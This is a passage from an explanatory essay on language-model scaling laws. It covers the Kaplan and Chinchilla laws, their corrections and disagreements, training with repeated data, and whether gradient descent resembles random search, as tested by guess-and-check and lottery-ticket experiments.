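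The minimum comes when the second term is about a tenth of the first. A developer should therefore stop training when the loss is still about 10 per cent above its final level. Researchers usually continued until the loss was perhaps 2 per cent above that level. The team estimated that stopping at 10 per cent would reach the same loss with 65 per cent less compute, using a model 2.7 times larger and about an eighth as many updates.

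As budgets grow, this calculation implies that the best model size rises as C^0.71. Direct measurement gave nearly the same answer:

N ∝ C^0.73

Ten times the compute should thus go toward training a model about five times larger on about twice as much text. With a billion times the compute, the model would be almost four million times larger and the text only about 270 times longer. Nearly all the additional text would go into larger batches, which many chips can process at once, so the number of updates would less than double.

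The team concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." Later researchers rejected this conclusion. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the exponent of 0.73 mainly to the team's decisions to use small models and leave embedding parameters out of the count.

### Why the network's shape hardly mattered

Two Transformers with the same number of parameters can have different shapes, such as many narrow layers or a few wide ones. Kaplan and colleagues varied the shape while holding N fixed, and the loss changed by only a few per cent. The loss of a network with 6 wide layers was within 3 per cent of that of one with 48 narrower layers. Only networks with a single layer or extreme proportions departed clearly from the trend.

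The type of network still mattered. The team also trained LSTMs, an older type that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones, where a model has to use information from much further back. Once researchers had chosen the Transformer, however, they did not have to search through thousands of shapes for one that worked.

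The team also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and a general sample of the web, although it had trained them only on WebText2. Loss on these collections was somewhat higher than on WebText2 but fell in parallel as the models grew. Loss on the other collections depended almost entirely on how well a model predicted WebText2, regardless of its depth or stage of training.

### Where the laws contradict each other

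Taken literally, the three power laws allow the loss to fall arbitrarily close to zero. That is impossible for real text, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one reasonable way. The average surprise left for a perfect predictor is the entropy of the language. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that this minimum depends on the text and on how many earlier tokens the predictor sees, not on the model.

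Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening in their results, but in section 6.3 of their paper they showed that their laws must fail at some point anyway. The argument compares two predictions for the same training run:

1. Under the rule for spending compute, a model that reads each text only once trains on about 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27 tokens, with C in petaFLOP/s-days.
2. The data law sets a lower limit on the loss for that many tokens. Since 0.27 × 0.095 is about 0.03, this limit falls as C^−0.03.
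3. The compute law predicts that the loss itself falls as C^−0.05, which is faster.
4. Beyond some amount of compute, the predicted loss is therefore lower than the data allows.

The two lines cross at about 10⁴ petaFLOP/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A model trained with that much compute would have about 10¹² parameters, train on roughly 10¹² tokens and reach a loss of 1.7 nats per token. At least one of the laws has to break down by that point.

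Kaplan and colleagues warned that these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, because a small change in an exponent greatly changes where the lines cross. For example, their paper also gives the rule in step 1 as 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26, and with those values the lines cross at about 10⁵ petaFLOP/s-days instead.

They conjectured that the crossing might mark the point at which a model has extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats per token a rough estimate of the entropy of language. WebText2 has about 4.3 characters per token, so this would be 0.57 bits per character, somewhat below the 0.7 that Gwern gives for people. The inference is bold because it rests on extrapolating two lines, neither of which had begun to bend.

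Henighan and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, found the same contradiction in models of small images and suggested a less dramatic explanation. Training is inefficient, so a model that reads a text once learns less from it than the data law allows. Larger models are less inefficient, which is partly why the compute law is steep. Once the inefficiency is gone, the loss can fall only as fast as the data law allows. If this is right, the crossing marks the end of a temporary gain and provides little information about the entropy of language. Even with the results from GPT-3, the team could not make a meaningful estimate of that entropy.

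Developers have since trained models with much more compute than at the crossing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that Meta used just under 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly ten times as much, to train Llama-3 70B, released in 2024. But this did not test the prediction directly, because the crossing depends on training data growing slowly as compute increases. Under the 2020 rule, a model trained with that much compute would have had about four trillion parameters and 400 billion tokens of training data. Llama-3 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on more than ten trillion tokens.

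Recent data also show no sign that prediction has stopped improving. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. These figures cannot confirm or refute the estimate of 1.7 nats, because the models were tested on OpenAI's own code, which has a different entropy from web pages. The trend is also plotted against release dates, so it does not show how much of the fall came from compute.

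### What the paper claimed, and what others read into it

The 2020 paper claims that, within the range the team tested, anyone who knows a model's size, data and compute can closely predict its loss. Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to keep improving and to need fewer examples to reach a given loss. They wrote that power laws mean diminishing returns. They did not forecast general intelligence. The closest they came was a remark at the start that most reasoning tasks can be expressed in language, which makes language a natural place to study AI.

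Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without following individual molecules. Physicists can derive the gas law from the behaviour of the molecules, but Kaplan and colleagues had no such derivation for their own laws. They acknowledged that without one it was hard to know when to trust them. They had also made little attempt to improve how models learn from small datasets, and they might have missed some training setting that affects the slopes.

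Most importantly, Kaplan and colleagues left open whether further falls in loss would make models better at useful tasks, and warned that a smooth curve could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. Similarly, an economy's total output may grow steadily without showing which inventions are behind the growth. A small fall in loss could matter a great deal, especially near the entropy of the text, where little predictable structure remains to be learned. The image models that Henighan and colleagues studied kept getting better at classifying pictures after their loss had nearly levelled off.

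The warning is consistent with the strong scaling hypothesis, that new abilities appear as loss falls, but is not evidence for it. Gwern argued for the hypothesis using GPT-3's abilities as well as its loss. More recently, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI use an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He regards progress in prediction as the key to understanding advances in AI.

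Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before any reinforcement learning. It can predict how strong a model will be at that stage, but it does not measure what the model learns afterwards, when developers train it to solve scientific problems and write code.

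## How have the first scaling laws been corrected?

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers should use most of any extra compute to make their models bigger, and for two years most developers did. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher (a DeepMind model) had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but their developers trained all three on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues then found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that such models were much too large for the amount of text used to train them.

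### Chinchilla

The team, also at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It then estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways:

1. It trained models of each size for four different lengths of time. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, it picked out the run with the lowest loss.
2. It fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model's size within each. Plotted against size, the loss formed a valley. Models that were too small could not learn enough, and models that were too large used up the budget on too little text.
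3. It fitted a single formula for the loss to the final results of all these runs.

According to the three methods, the best model size grew as C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46, and the best amount of data grew as C^0.50, C^0.51 and C^0.54. Model size and data should therefore grow about equally. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about three times larger on about three times as much text, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model about five times larger on about twice as much.

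To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. It outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher. Running Chinchilla also takes about a quarter of the arithmetic per token, because it has a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

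### The formula and a worked prediction

The formula from the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the original estimates and obtained

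L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, N is 7 × 10¹⁰, and raising it to the power 0.3478 gives about 5,900. The size term is therefore 482/5,900, or 0.082 nats. D is 1.4 × 10¹², which gives about 27,700 when raised to the power 0.3658, so the data term is 0.075. The same calculation for Gopher shows what was wrong with it:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
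| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| E | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss, in nats per token | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from a shortage of training text. Making the model four times smaller raised the loss by 0.03 nats but freed enough compute to train on more text, which lowered the loss by almost 0.06. A compute budget is best used when limited model size and limited text add roughly equal amounts to the loss, as they do for Chinchilla.

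### The loss that scale cannot remove

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, for which the 2020 formulas had no term.

After "My favourite colour is", for example, even a perfect predictor could only give each colour a probability equal to how often people write it there. An E of 1.817 nats corresponds to choosing among about 6.2 equally likely tokens, compared with 7.2 for Chinchilla's predicted loss. A model that reached E would have nothing left to learn about predicting the next token in that kind of text from the previous ones. The formula does not predict what else such a model could do.

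In the Chinchilla formula, only the part of the loss above the floor, E, follows a power law. With the best balance of model size and data, that part shrinks with compute as C^−0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it and fifty times removes half. But the total loss falls little, because E makes up most of it. If Chinchilla had ten times the parameters and data, which would take a hundred times the compute, its predicted loss would fall only from 1.97 to 1.89, about 4 per cent. The 2020 compute law predicts a fall of 21 per cent for the same increase, however low the loss already is.

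Researchers infer E from how the curves bend rather than measuring it directly, and the estimate depends on the fit. The original estimate of 1.69 would put Chinchilla 0.23 nats above the floor, while the corrected one puts it 0.16 above. E also depends on the text and on how researchers split it into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues drew their estimate of 1.7 nats from crossing lines fitted to different text and a different set of tokens, so its closeness to these values does not confirm it.

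### Errors in Chinchilla's own fit

The third method had put the ideal model for Gopher's compute budget at 40 billion parameters, oddly far below the 70 billion that the team chose for Chinchilla. To check this result, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, because they did not have the original data.

The formula in the paper fitted these points badly for two reasons. First, Hoffmann and colleagues printed the exponent β as 0.28 when their own value was 0.2849, and this rounding inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. Second, their fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before it had found the best values. This mistake also made the results look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated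 that such narrow margins of error would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed the mistake.

The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in agreement with the other two methods. With the corrected constants, the team's formula for the best model size gives 72 billion parameters for Gopher's budget, almost exactly Chinchilla's size. The correction therefore strengthened the main result. But Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a summary of the replication, lists studies that had already used the faulty values to weigh training costs against running costs, to estimate carbon footprints and to choose the size of a small open-source model.

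### Why the two papers disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, which reduces the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same number of training tokens and the same schedule for all their models. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that a loss recorded partway through such a run is higher than it would be in a run planned to end at that point, because the learning rate has not yet come down. This error would be largest for the shortest runs, which matter most at small budgets. The best models at small budgets would therefore look smaller than they should, and the best size would seem to grow too fast as budgets increased.

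Diogo Almeida, who worked on training methods at OpenAI at the time, returned to this explanation in July 2026 in a blog post called "Scaling Laws, Honestly". According to an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, Almeida called the problem a bug and admitted having missed it too. As the learning rate approached zero, progress slowed, making it look as though more data had stopped helping. Almeida asked only for a correction to the 2020 paper, but the article accused OpenAI of deceiving the whole industry. It also reported that French models reach a given level of grammatical ability 50 to 100 times more efficiently than English ones. A reply, *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), traced that claim to a reader's comment under Almeida's post.

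Experiments point to a different cause, the range of model sizes in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study and its omission of embedding parameters. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song assumed the Chinchilla formula was true and simulated 20 models in that size range, leaving out the embedding parameters. The best model size then appeared to grow with compute C as C^0.74 to C^0.78, close to the exponent of 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reported.

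Leaving out the embeddings has this effect because their share of a model's parameters falls from large to tiny as the model grows. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has nearly 5 million embedding parameters, while a model with 100 million non-embedding parameters has about 22 million. The total grows about 21-fold between the two models, but a researcher who ignores embeddings counts a 100-fold increase.

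Pearce and Song also trained real models, though only with up to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from a Kaplan-style learning-rate schedule to a Chinchilla-style one raised it from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation implies that it should fall.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result on two datasets and then brought it into close agreement with Chinchilla's in three steps. They counted the computation in the network's last layer, which turns its output into a probability for every possible token. They shortened the warm-up, the period at the start when the learning rate rises, because it had taken up too much of the small models' training. They also tuned other training settings separately for each model size. A constant learning rate led to the same balance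 between model size and data as a carefully reduced one. The schedule for reducing the rate may have contributed to the discrepancy in 2020, but the discrepancy can be explained without it.

A later study helps explain why a counting error could matter so much. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper did not match the model designs listed beside them, differing by up to 15.2 per cent from those given by a standard formula. Both sets of counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter at every budget. The researchers then introduced much larger errors on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters but left it the same for all budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount made the ratio drift as budgets grew, because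 the same amount is a larger share of a small model. Leaving out embeddings is roughly like subtracting a fixed amount.

### Why developers train past the Chinchilla ratio

Chinchilla's rule covers only how to get the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute. In June 2026 the AI researcher Lilian Weng, in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, described dividing compute between model size and data as the core purpose of scaling laws. But a company that expects many users also has to pay to run the model, which favours a smaller one.

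Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. If the corrected Chinchilla formula applied to it, its loss would be about 2.02, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.97, even though training took about 20 per cent more compute. But the model needs only about a ninth as much arithmetic as Chinchilla for each token it reads or writes. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, found that scaling laws still predict the performance of models trained well past the Chinchilla ratio. Training past that ratio does not contradict the formula, because developers now also aim to reduce the compute needed to run the model.

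### When fresh text runs out

Chinchilla's rule also requires far more text than the one it replaced. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with N parameters takes about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² floating-point operations (FLOP). A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP is therefore best spent on about 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, and a budget a hundred times larger needs about 180 trillion tokens. The stock of public text written by people is growing more slowly than this demand, so developers increasingly train for more than one pass, called an epoch, over the same text.

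*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, 2025) reported that, for a fixed amount of compute, repeating the data for up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as using fresh data. With more repetition, the value of additional compute eventually fell to zero. The paper proposed replacing D, the amount of data in the Chinchilla formula, with a smaller "effective" amount that approaches a ceiling as the number of epochs grows.

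Repetition can do more than stop helping, however. It can make a model overfit, so that its loss on new text rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and D = U × (1 + R) is the total number of tokens, including repeats. P measures how much repetition hurts under a given training method. The penalty grows with model size because larger models memorise more easily.

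Lovelace and colleagues tested a more flexible version of this law by training the model that each formula predicted would be best. In one comparison, they limited each model to 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, led to a model with 700 million parameters, trained for 10 epochs, with a perplexity of 20.4. Muennighoff's law led to 950 million parameters, 7 epochs and a perplexity of 19.3. The new law led to 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs and the lowest perplexity, 17.7. The researchers also found that strong weight decay, which continually pulls parameters towards zero, cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

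Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs

This comes to about 5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at 300. Repeating one portion of the text several times in a row before moving on gave a much worse loss than spreading the repeats across the whole run.

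With a fixed collection of text, the best number of epochs fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. For a collection of 500 million tokens, Chai and Xiong estimated that a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs would reach the lowest loss. Using more compute than that, in any way within the range they studied, would increase the loss. Lovelace and colleagues, by contrast, recommend continuing to enlarge the model while reducing the number of epochs. The studies used different training methods, and the effect of weight decay suggests that this could explain some of the disagreement.

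Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a broader replacement for the Chinchilla formula that also corrects its predictions for very small datasets. As the amount of data approaches zero, the Chinchilla formula predicts an unlimited loss, but even uniform guessing among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.4 nats. Their formula keeps the loss between this value and E, and separates the number of different examples from the total number seen. It had a lower error than existing formulas in 16 of 18 tests of predicting results for larger budgets or datasets. The formula predicts that a model trained on a limited amount of text never reaches E, even with unlimited compute.

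Developers can also produce synthetic data, which is text written by a model. How well it substitutes for fresh text depends on where its information comes from. If a model only rephrases what it has already learned, its output contains no new facts about the world, although the new wording may make old facts easier to learn. But when a proof checker or a test suite rejects wrong answers, the remaining text contains information about which answers are right that the model may not have had. The laws above make no distinction between these two kinds of text, so they cannot be used to estimate how far synthetic data would relieve a shortage.

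### What survived

All of these corrections preserve the smooth decline in loss. Researchers with different data, training methods and model designs keep finding that they can predict the loss of a larger run from smaller ones. The corrections did change the constants and drop the rule of putting most new compute into bigger models. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a good estimate only for one goal and only when text is plentiful. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* cites a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, which found that the fitted values depend heavily on how researchers set up their experiments.

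The weak scaling hypothesis also needs rewording. Taken literally, it means that test loss falls as a power law of compute, which is false under the Chinchilla formula because the curve flattens as it approaches E. The evidence better fits the claim that the loss above E falls as a power law, provided that developers increase model size and fresh data together. The need for fresh data also counts against the idea that more computation is enough by itself. Chinchilla did better than Gopher with the same amount of compute because it was trained on more text, and in Chai and Xiong's experiments, extra computation on text that a model had already seen many times could make the model worse.

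## Is training a neural network a random search?

A scaling law predicts the loss at the end of a training run but does not describe how training reaches that loss. Chance affects the starting parameters and the choice of training text, but the loss guides every update. But a few experiments have found good networks by guessing alone, and these are the best evidence for the enumeration picture.

### One step of gradient descent

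Before training, a program sets the parameters to small random numbers. The numbers have to differ, because units that started out identical would receive identical changes and remain copies of each other. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then repeats four operations:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. Run the network on the batch and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient, g, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased.
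4. Move every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss.

If θ is the list of all the parameters, the update is

θ_new = θ − η × g

where η is the learning rate. Suppose η is 0.01. A parameter with a gradient of 2 falls by 0.02, and one with a gradient of −0.5 rises by 0.005. Developers often use refinements such as Adam, which adjusts the size of each parameter's steps according to its recent gradients.

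"Stochastic" means random and refers to how the batches are chosen. The gradient for one batch differs from the gradient for the whole training set, but the errors average to zero over many random batches. A batch 100 times larger typically has an error ten times smaller.

Backpropagation computes the gradient with surprisingly little computation. It works backwards through the layers, reusing earlier calculations, and obtains the slope of the loss for every parameter in one pass. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, calculating the loss and the gradient together takes about three times as much computation as calculating the loss alone, whatever the size of the network. Without backpropagation, a researcher could nudge one parameter at a time and see how the loss changed, but a network with a billion parameters would need about a billion evaluations of the loss for a single update.

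A random direction is a very poor substitute for the gradient. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they agree exactly and 0 if they are at right angles. In d dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and the gradient averages 1/d, because the squares of a unit vector's d components add up to 1 and, for a random direction, are equal on average. With a billion parameters, the cosine is typically about 0.00003 in magnitude. A small random step therefore changes the loss about 30,000 times less than an equally long step along the gradient, and it raises the loss half the time.

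### Three searches compared

A simple example shows how much this matters. Let the loss be a round bowl in d dimensions, with its lowest point at zero:

L = ½ × (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

Each search has to get from a distance of 1 to within 0.1 of the lowest point, which reduces the loss a hundredfold.

Blind guessing picks points at random from the ball of radius 1. The target is a ball a tenth as wide, so it fills 1/10^d of the space, and the expected number of guesses is 10^d. Random local search takes a small random step and goes back if the loss has risen. With the best step length, it closes about 0.2/d of the remaining distance to the minimum per try, so it needs about 11 × d tries. Gradient descent uses the gradient, which at any point x is x itself, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each update multiplies the distance by 0.9, and 22 updates are enough. Counting each update as three evaluations,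 gradient descent needs 66 evaluations.

| Parameters | Blind guessing | Random local search | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^100 | about 1,100 | 66 |
| 1 million | 10^1,000,000 | about 11 million | 66 |
| 1 billion | 10^1,000,000,000 | about 11 billion | 66 |

Random local search is already guided, like Dawkins's weasel program, because it keeps changes that improve the result. But each try shows only whether one direction was better or worse, while a gradient gives the slope for every parameter at once.

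The round bowl makes gradient descent look faster than it usually is. If a bowl is much steeper in some directions than in others, the learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress slow in the shallowest. The number of updates then grows with the ratio between the two curvatures. The loss of a real network is far more irregular than a bowl, which is one reason Kaplan and colleagues needed 250,000 updates for a standard run. Blind guessing would still need vastly more tries.

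### What the convergence theorems guarantee

In *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951), the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied how to find the input at which a function reaches a target value when every measurement is noisy. Their method adjusts the input after each measurement, using smaller and smaller steps. For a function that only increases, they proved that it converges on the right input if the step sizes a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on satisfy two conditions:

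a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … = ∞

a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + … < ∞

The first condition ensures that the steps can cover any distance, however bad the starting point, and the second ensures that they shrink fast enough for the noise to cancel out. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both.

SGD applies the same idea to the gradient, searching for a point where its average is zero. If the loss is shaped like a single bowl, that point is the bottom, and SGD will find the best parameters under mild conditions. A neural network's loss has many valleys. For smooth losses of this kind, later mathematicians, including Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis in 2000, could prove only that the gradient approaches zero. The search ends somewhere flat, which could be the bottom of the deepest valley, the bottom of a shallow one, or a saddle, where the surface curves up in some directions and down in others. A run that starts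 in a shallow valley may never leave it if its steps keep shrinking.

In practice, large networks seem to avoid the worst local minima. *Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning* (2023) attributes this to noise and to the number of dimensions. A point is a local minimum only if the loss surface curves up in every direction, and when there are a billion directions, at least one nearly always leads down. Some theorems guarantee that gradient descent brings the training loss of extremely wide networks close to zero. But a network can achieve this by memorising its examples, so the theorems do not guarantee that it will work well on new ones.

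Another algorithm, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, comes closer to the guarantee in the enumeration picture. It adds extra noise to each update, so the search never settles and in the long run visits every region of the parameter space, spending more time where the loss is low. It would eventually reach the best network, but Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, point out that this takes an unrealistically long time. The best network is also only the one with the lowest loss that the chosen architecture can reach. The same guarantee applies to a network with ten parameters, which could not be intelligent however long the search went on.

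### Guessing until a network fits

Modern networks can fit their training data in a vast number of ways, many of which fail on new data. Researchers have long suspected that gradient descent favours fits that also work on new data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested this by searching for networks without gradient descent. Their "guess and check" method sets every parameter to a random number between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network classifies every training image correctly.

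Chiang and colleagues tested only tiny tasks, with between 2 and 32 training images from two classes, such as two handwritten digits. They used LeNet, a small image network, with just over 10,000 parameters. A network of this size can classify every training image correctly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Yet the networks found by guessing were about as accurate on new images as networks trained by SGD with a similar loss. The team proposed the volume hypothesis: among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that also work on new data take up much more of the space than those that don't.

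The result depends on comparing networks with a similar loss. Guessing mostly produced networks that classified the training images correctly by a narrow margin. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge in slides about the work that SGD would have done much better if they had compared averages. They also tried larger training sets, but for these they replaced pure guessing with methods that improve on the best network found so far, and they note that these results do not directly support the volume hypothesis.

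Guessing probably works at all because random networks tend to be simple. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that many more parameter settings produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour. If a task needs only a few units, the rest can take almost any values that keep them from interfering. Similarly, a monkey typing computer programs would write a given short program far more often than a given long one. Simple rules that fit the training data usually carry over to new data. *Neural Redshift* (2024) supports this explanation, reporting that guess and check still works with a different loss function but fails with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simplicity.

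In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared networks trained by SGD with random networks that fit the same 10,000 training images. They trained up to a million networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and recorded how each labelled the same 100 test images. Of the about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible labellings, a few tens accounted for 90 per cent of the SGD results, and the same ones dominated among the random networks. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. They found similar agreement with other optimisers, and with pictures of clothing and film reviews as data.

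Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process to study random networks that fit the training data. This statistical model approximates an infinitely wide network and lets researchers calculate the effect of the data directly, without guessing networks until one fits. Someone who labelled 10,000 images by tossing a coin would get them all right only once in about 10^3,010 attempts. The result is evidence about which of the networks that fit the data SGD will find, but it provides no way of finding one by chance.

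### Replies to the guessing experiments

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the original comparison. Starting parameters between −1 and 1 are unusually large for this network. They make its outputs so extreme that the loss and the gradient almost vanish as soon as the answers are correct, so SGD stopped improving too early. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks for each method. With the original starting range, SGD was right on 83.6 per cent of test images and guessing was right on 82.8 per cent. With a standard starting range, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while the accuracy of guessing did not change.

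When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guessing had found, nearly all of them improved. Making the networks wider also helped SGD but not guessing. Some of SGD's success in these experiments must therefore come from the way it searches. Making networks deeper hurt both methods or left SGD unchanged, although Peleg and Hein suspect this was because they had so little data. They could not test larger training sets because the time guessing takes grows exponentially with the number of images.

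Mathematical results since then are mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified network that reconstructs a table of numbers from incomplete measurements. It proves that as the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one network at random and ignoring the data. Earlier proofs show that gradient descent can still do well in that case. But as a version of the network gets deeper, guess and check approaches perfect reconstruction.

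Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. Suppose that a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, could explain the data. If someone picks at random from all the larger networks, W units wide and D layers deep, that fit n training examples, the chance of a wrong prediction on new data is at most about

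w × d × W × D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. The small network can sit inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, and these outnumber the settings that fit the examples but predict badly. If a network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep is enough, someone choosing among networks 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep would need many more than 300,000 examples, but the requirement does not grow in line with the large network's capacity to memorise. The result does not contradict that of Alexander and colleagues, whose theorem about width covers other kinds of unit.

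Madhow and Wang call this the "dumbest possible" learning rule and add that nobody could feasibly carry it out. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that randomly initializing Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, would immediately produce a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained one. The chance was about one in 10^360,000,000, which is roughly as likely as the 200,000 chimpanzees described earlier typing the complete works of Shakespeare in each of 48 universes.

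The estimate could be far from the true value, and counting other networks that predict text equally well would raise the odds by an unknown amount. But Pythia 31M is thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, and the chance of guessing it fell steadily during training, which suggests that models that have learned more are harder to find by chance.

The volume hypothesis could therefore be largely right without supporting the enumeration picture. It concerns why a network that fits its training data also works on new data, not how to find a network that fits. Outside the smallest tasks, only guided search has found one.

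### Lucky starting points

In the lottery ticket hypothesis, chance plays a different role, through the random values a network starts with. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained networks to recognise images, removed the weakest connections, and reset the rest to their original random values. They then trained the smaller networks and repeated the process. The smaller networks matched the accuracy of the full ones with 10 to 20 per cent of the connections, or fewer.

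Frankle and Carbin took a network with 266,000 connections, kept 21 per cent of them, and trained these from their original starting values. The smaller network reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38 per cent sooner than the full one. With new random starting values, it took 2.5 times as long as it had with the original ones and was half a percentage point less accurate, so the starting values mattered as well as the pattern of connections. Frankle and Carbin called such small networks winning tickets, and suggested that large networks are easier to train because they contain more of them.

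The lottery ticket hypothesis resembles Gwern's explanation of scaling, in which a large network contains a vast number of smaller ones and one of them is likely to work. A network with 266,000 connections contains about 10^80,000 smaller networks, too many for training to test one at a time. Frankle and Carbin found their "winning tickets", the smaller networks that train well, only after training the whole network, and each ticket then had to be trained separately. They described the idea that SGD seeks out lucky connections as an "untested conjecture". Their experiments show that lucky starting weights can make a guided search faster, at least on small image tasks.

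Random guessing becomes much more effective after pretraining. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the parameters of pretrained language models, typically making 5,000 altered copies. They kept the 50 copies that did best on a set of training problems and let them vote on each new answer. With the same amount of training compute, this method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry tasks, for models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters.

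Voting accounts for part of this success, since it also improved models trained in the usual ways. Another part was a superficial gain from putting answers in the expected format. On one set of school mathematics problems, the altered copies of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 86.7 per cent. About 19 points of that came from formatting, and 12 from solving problems that the original model had got wrong.

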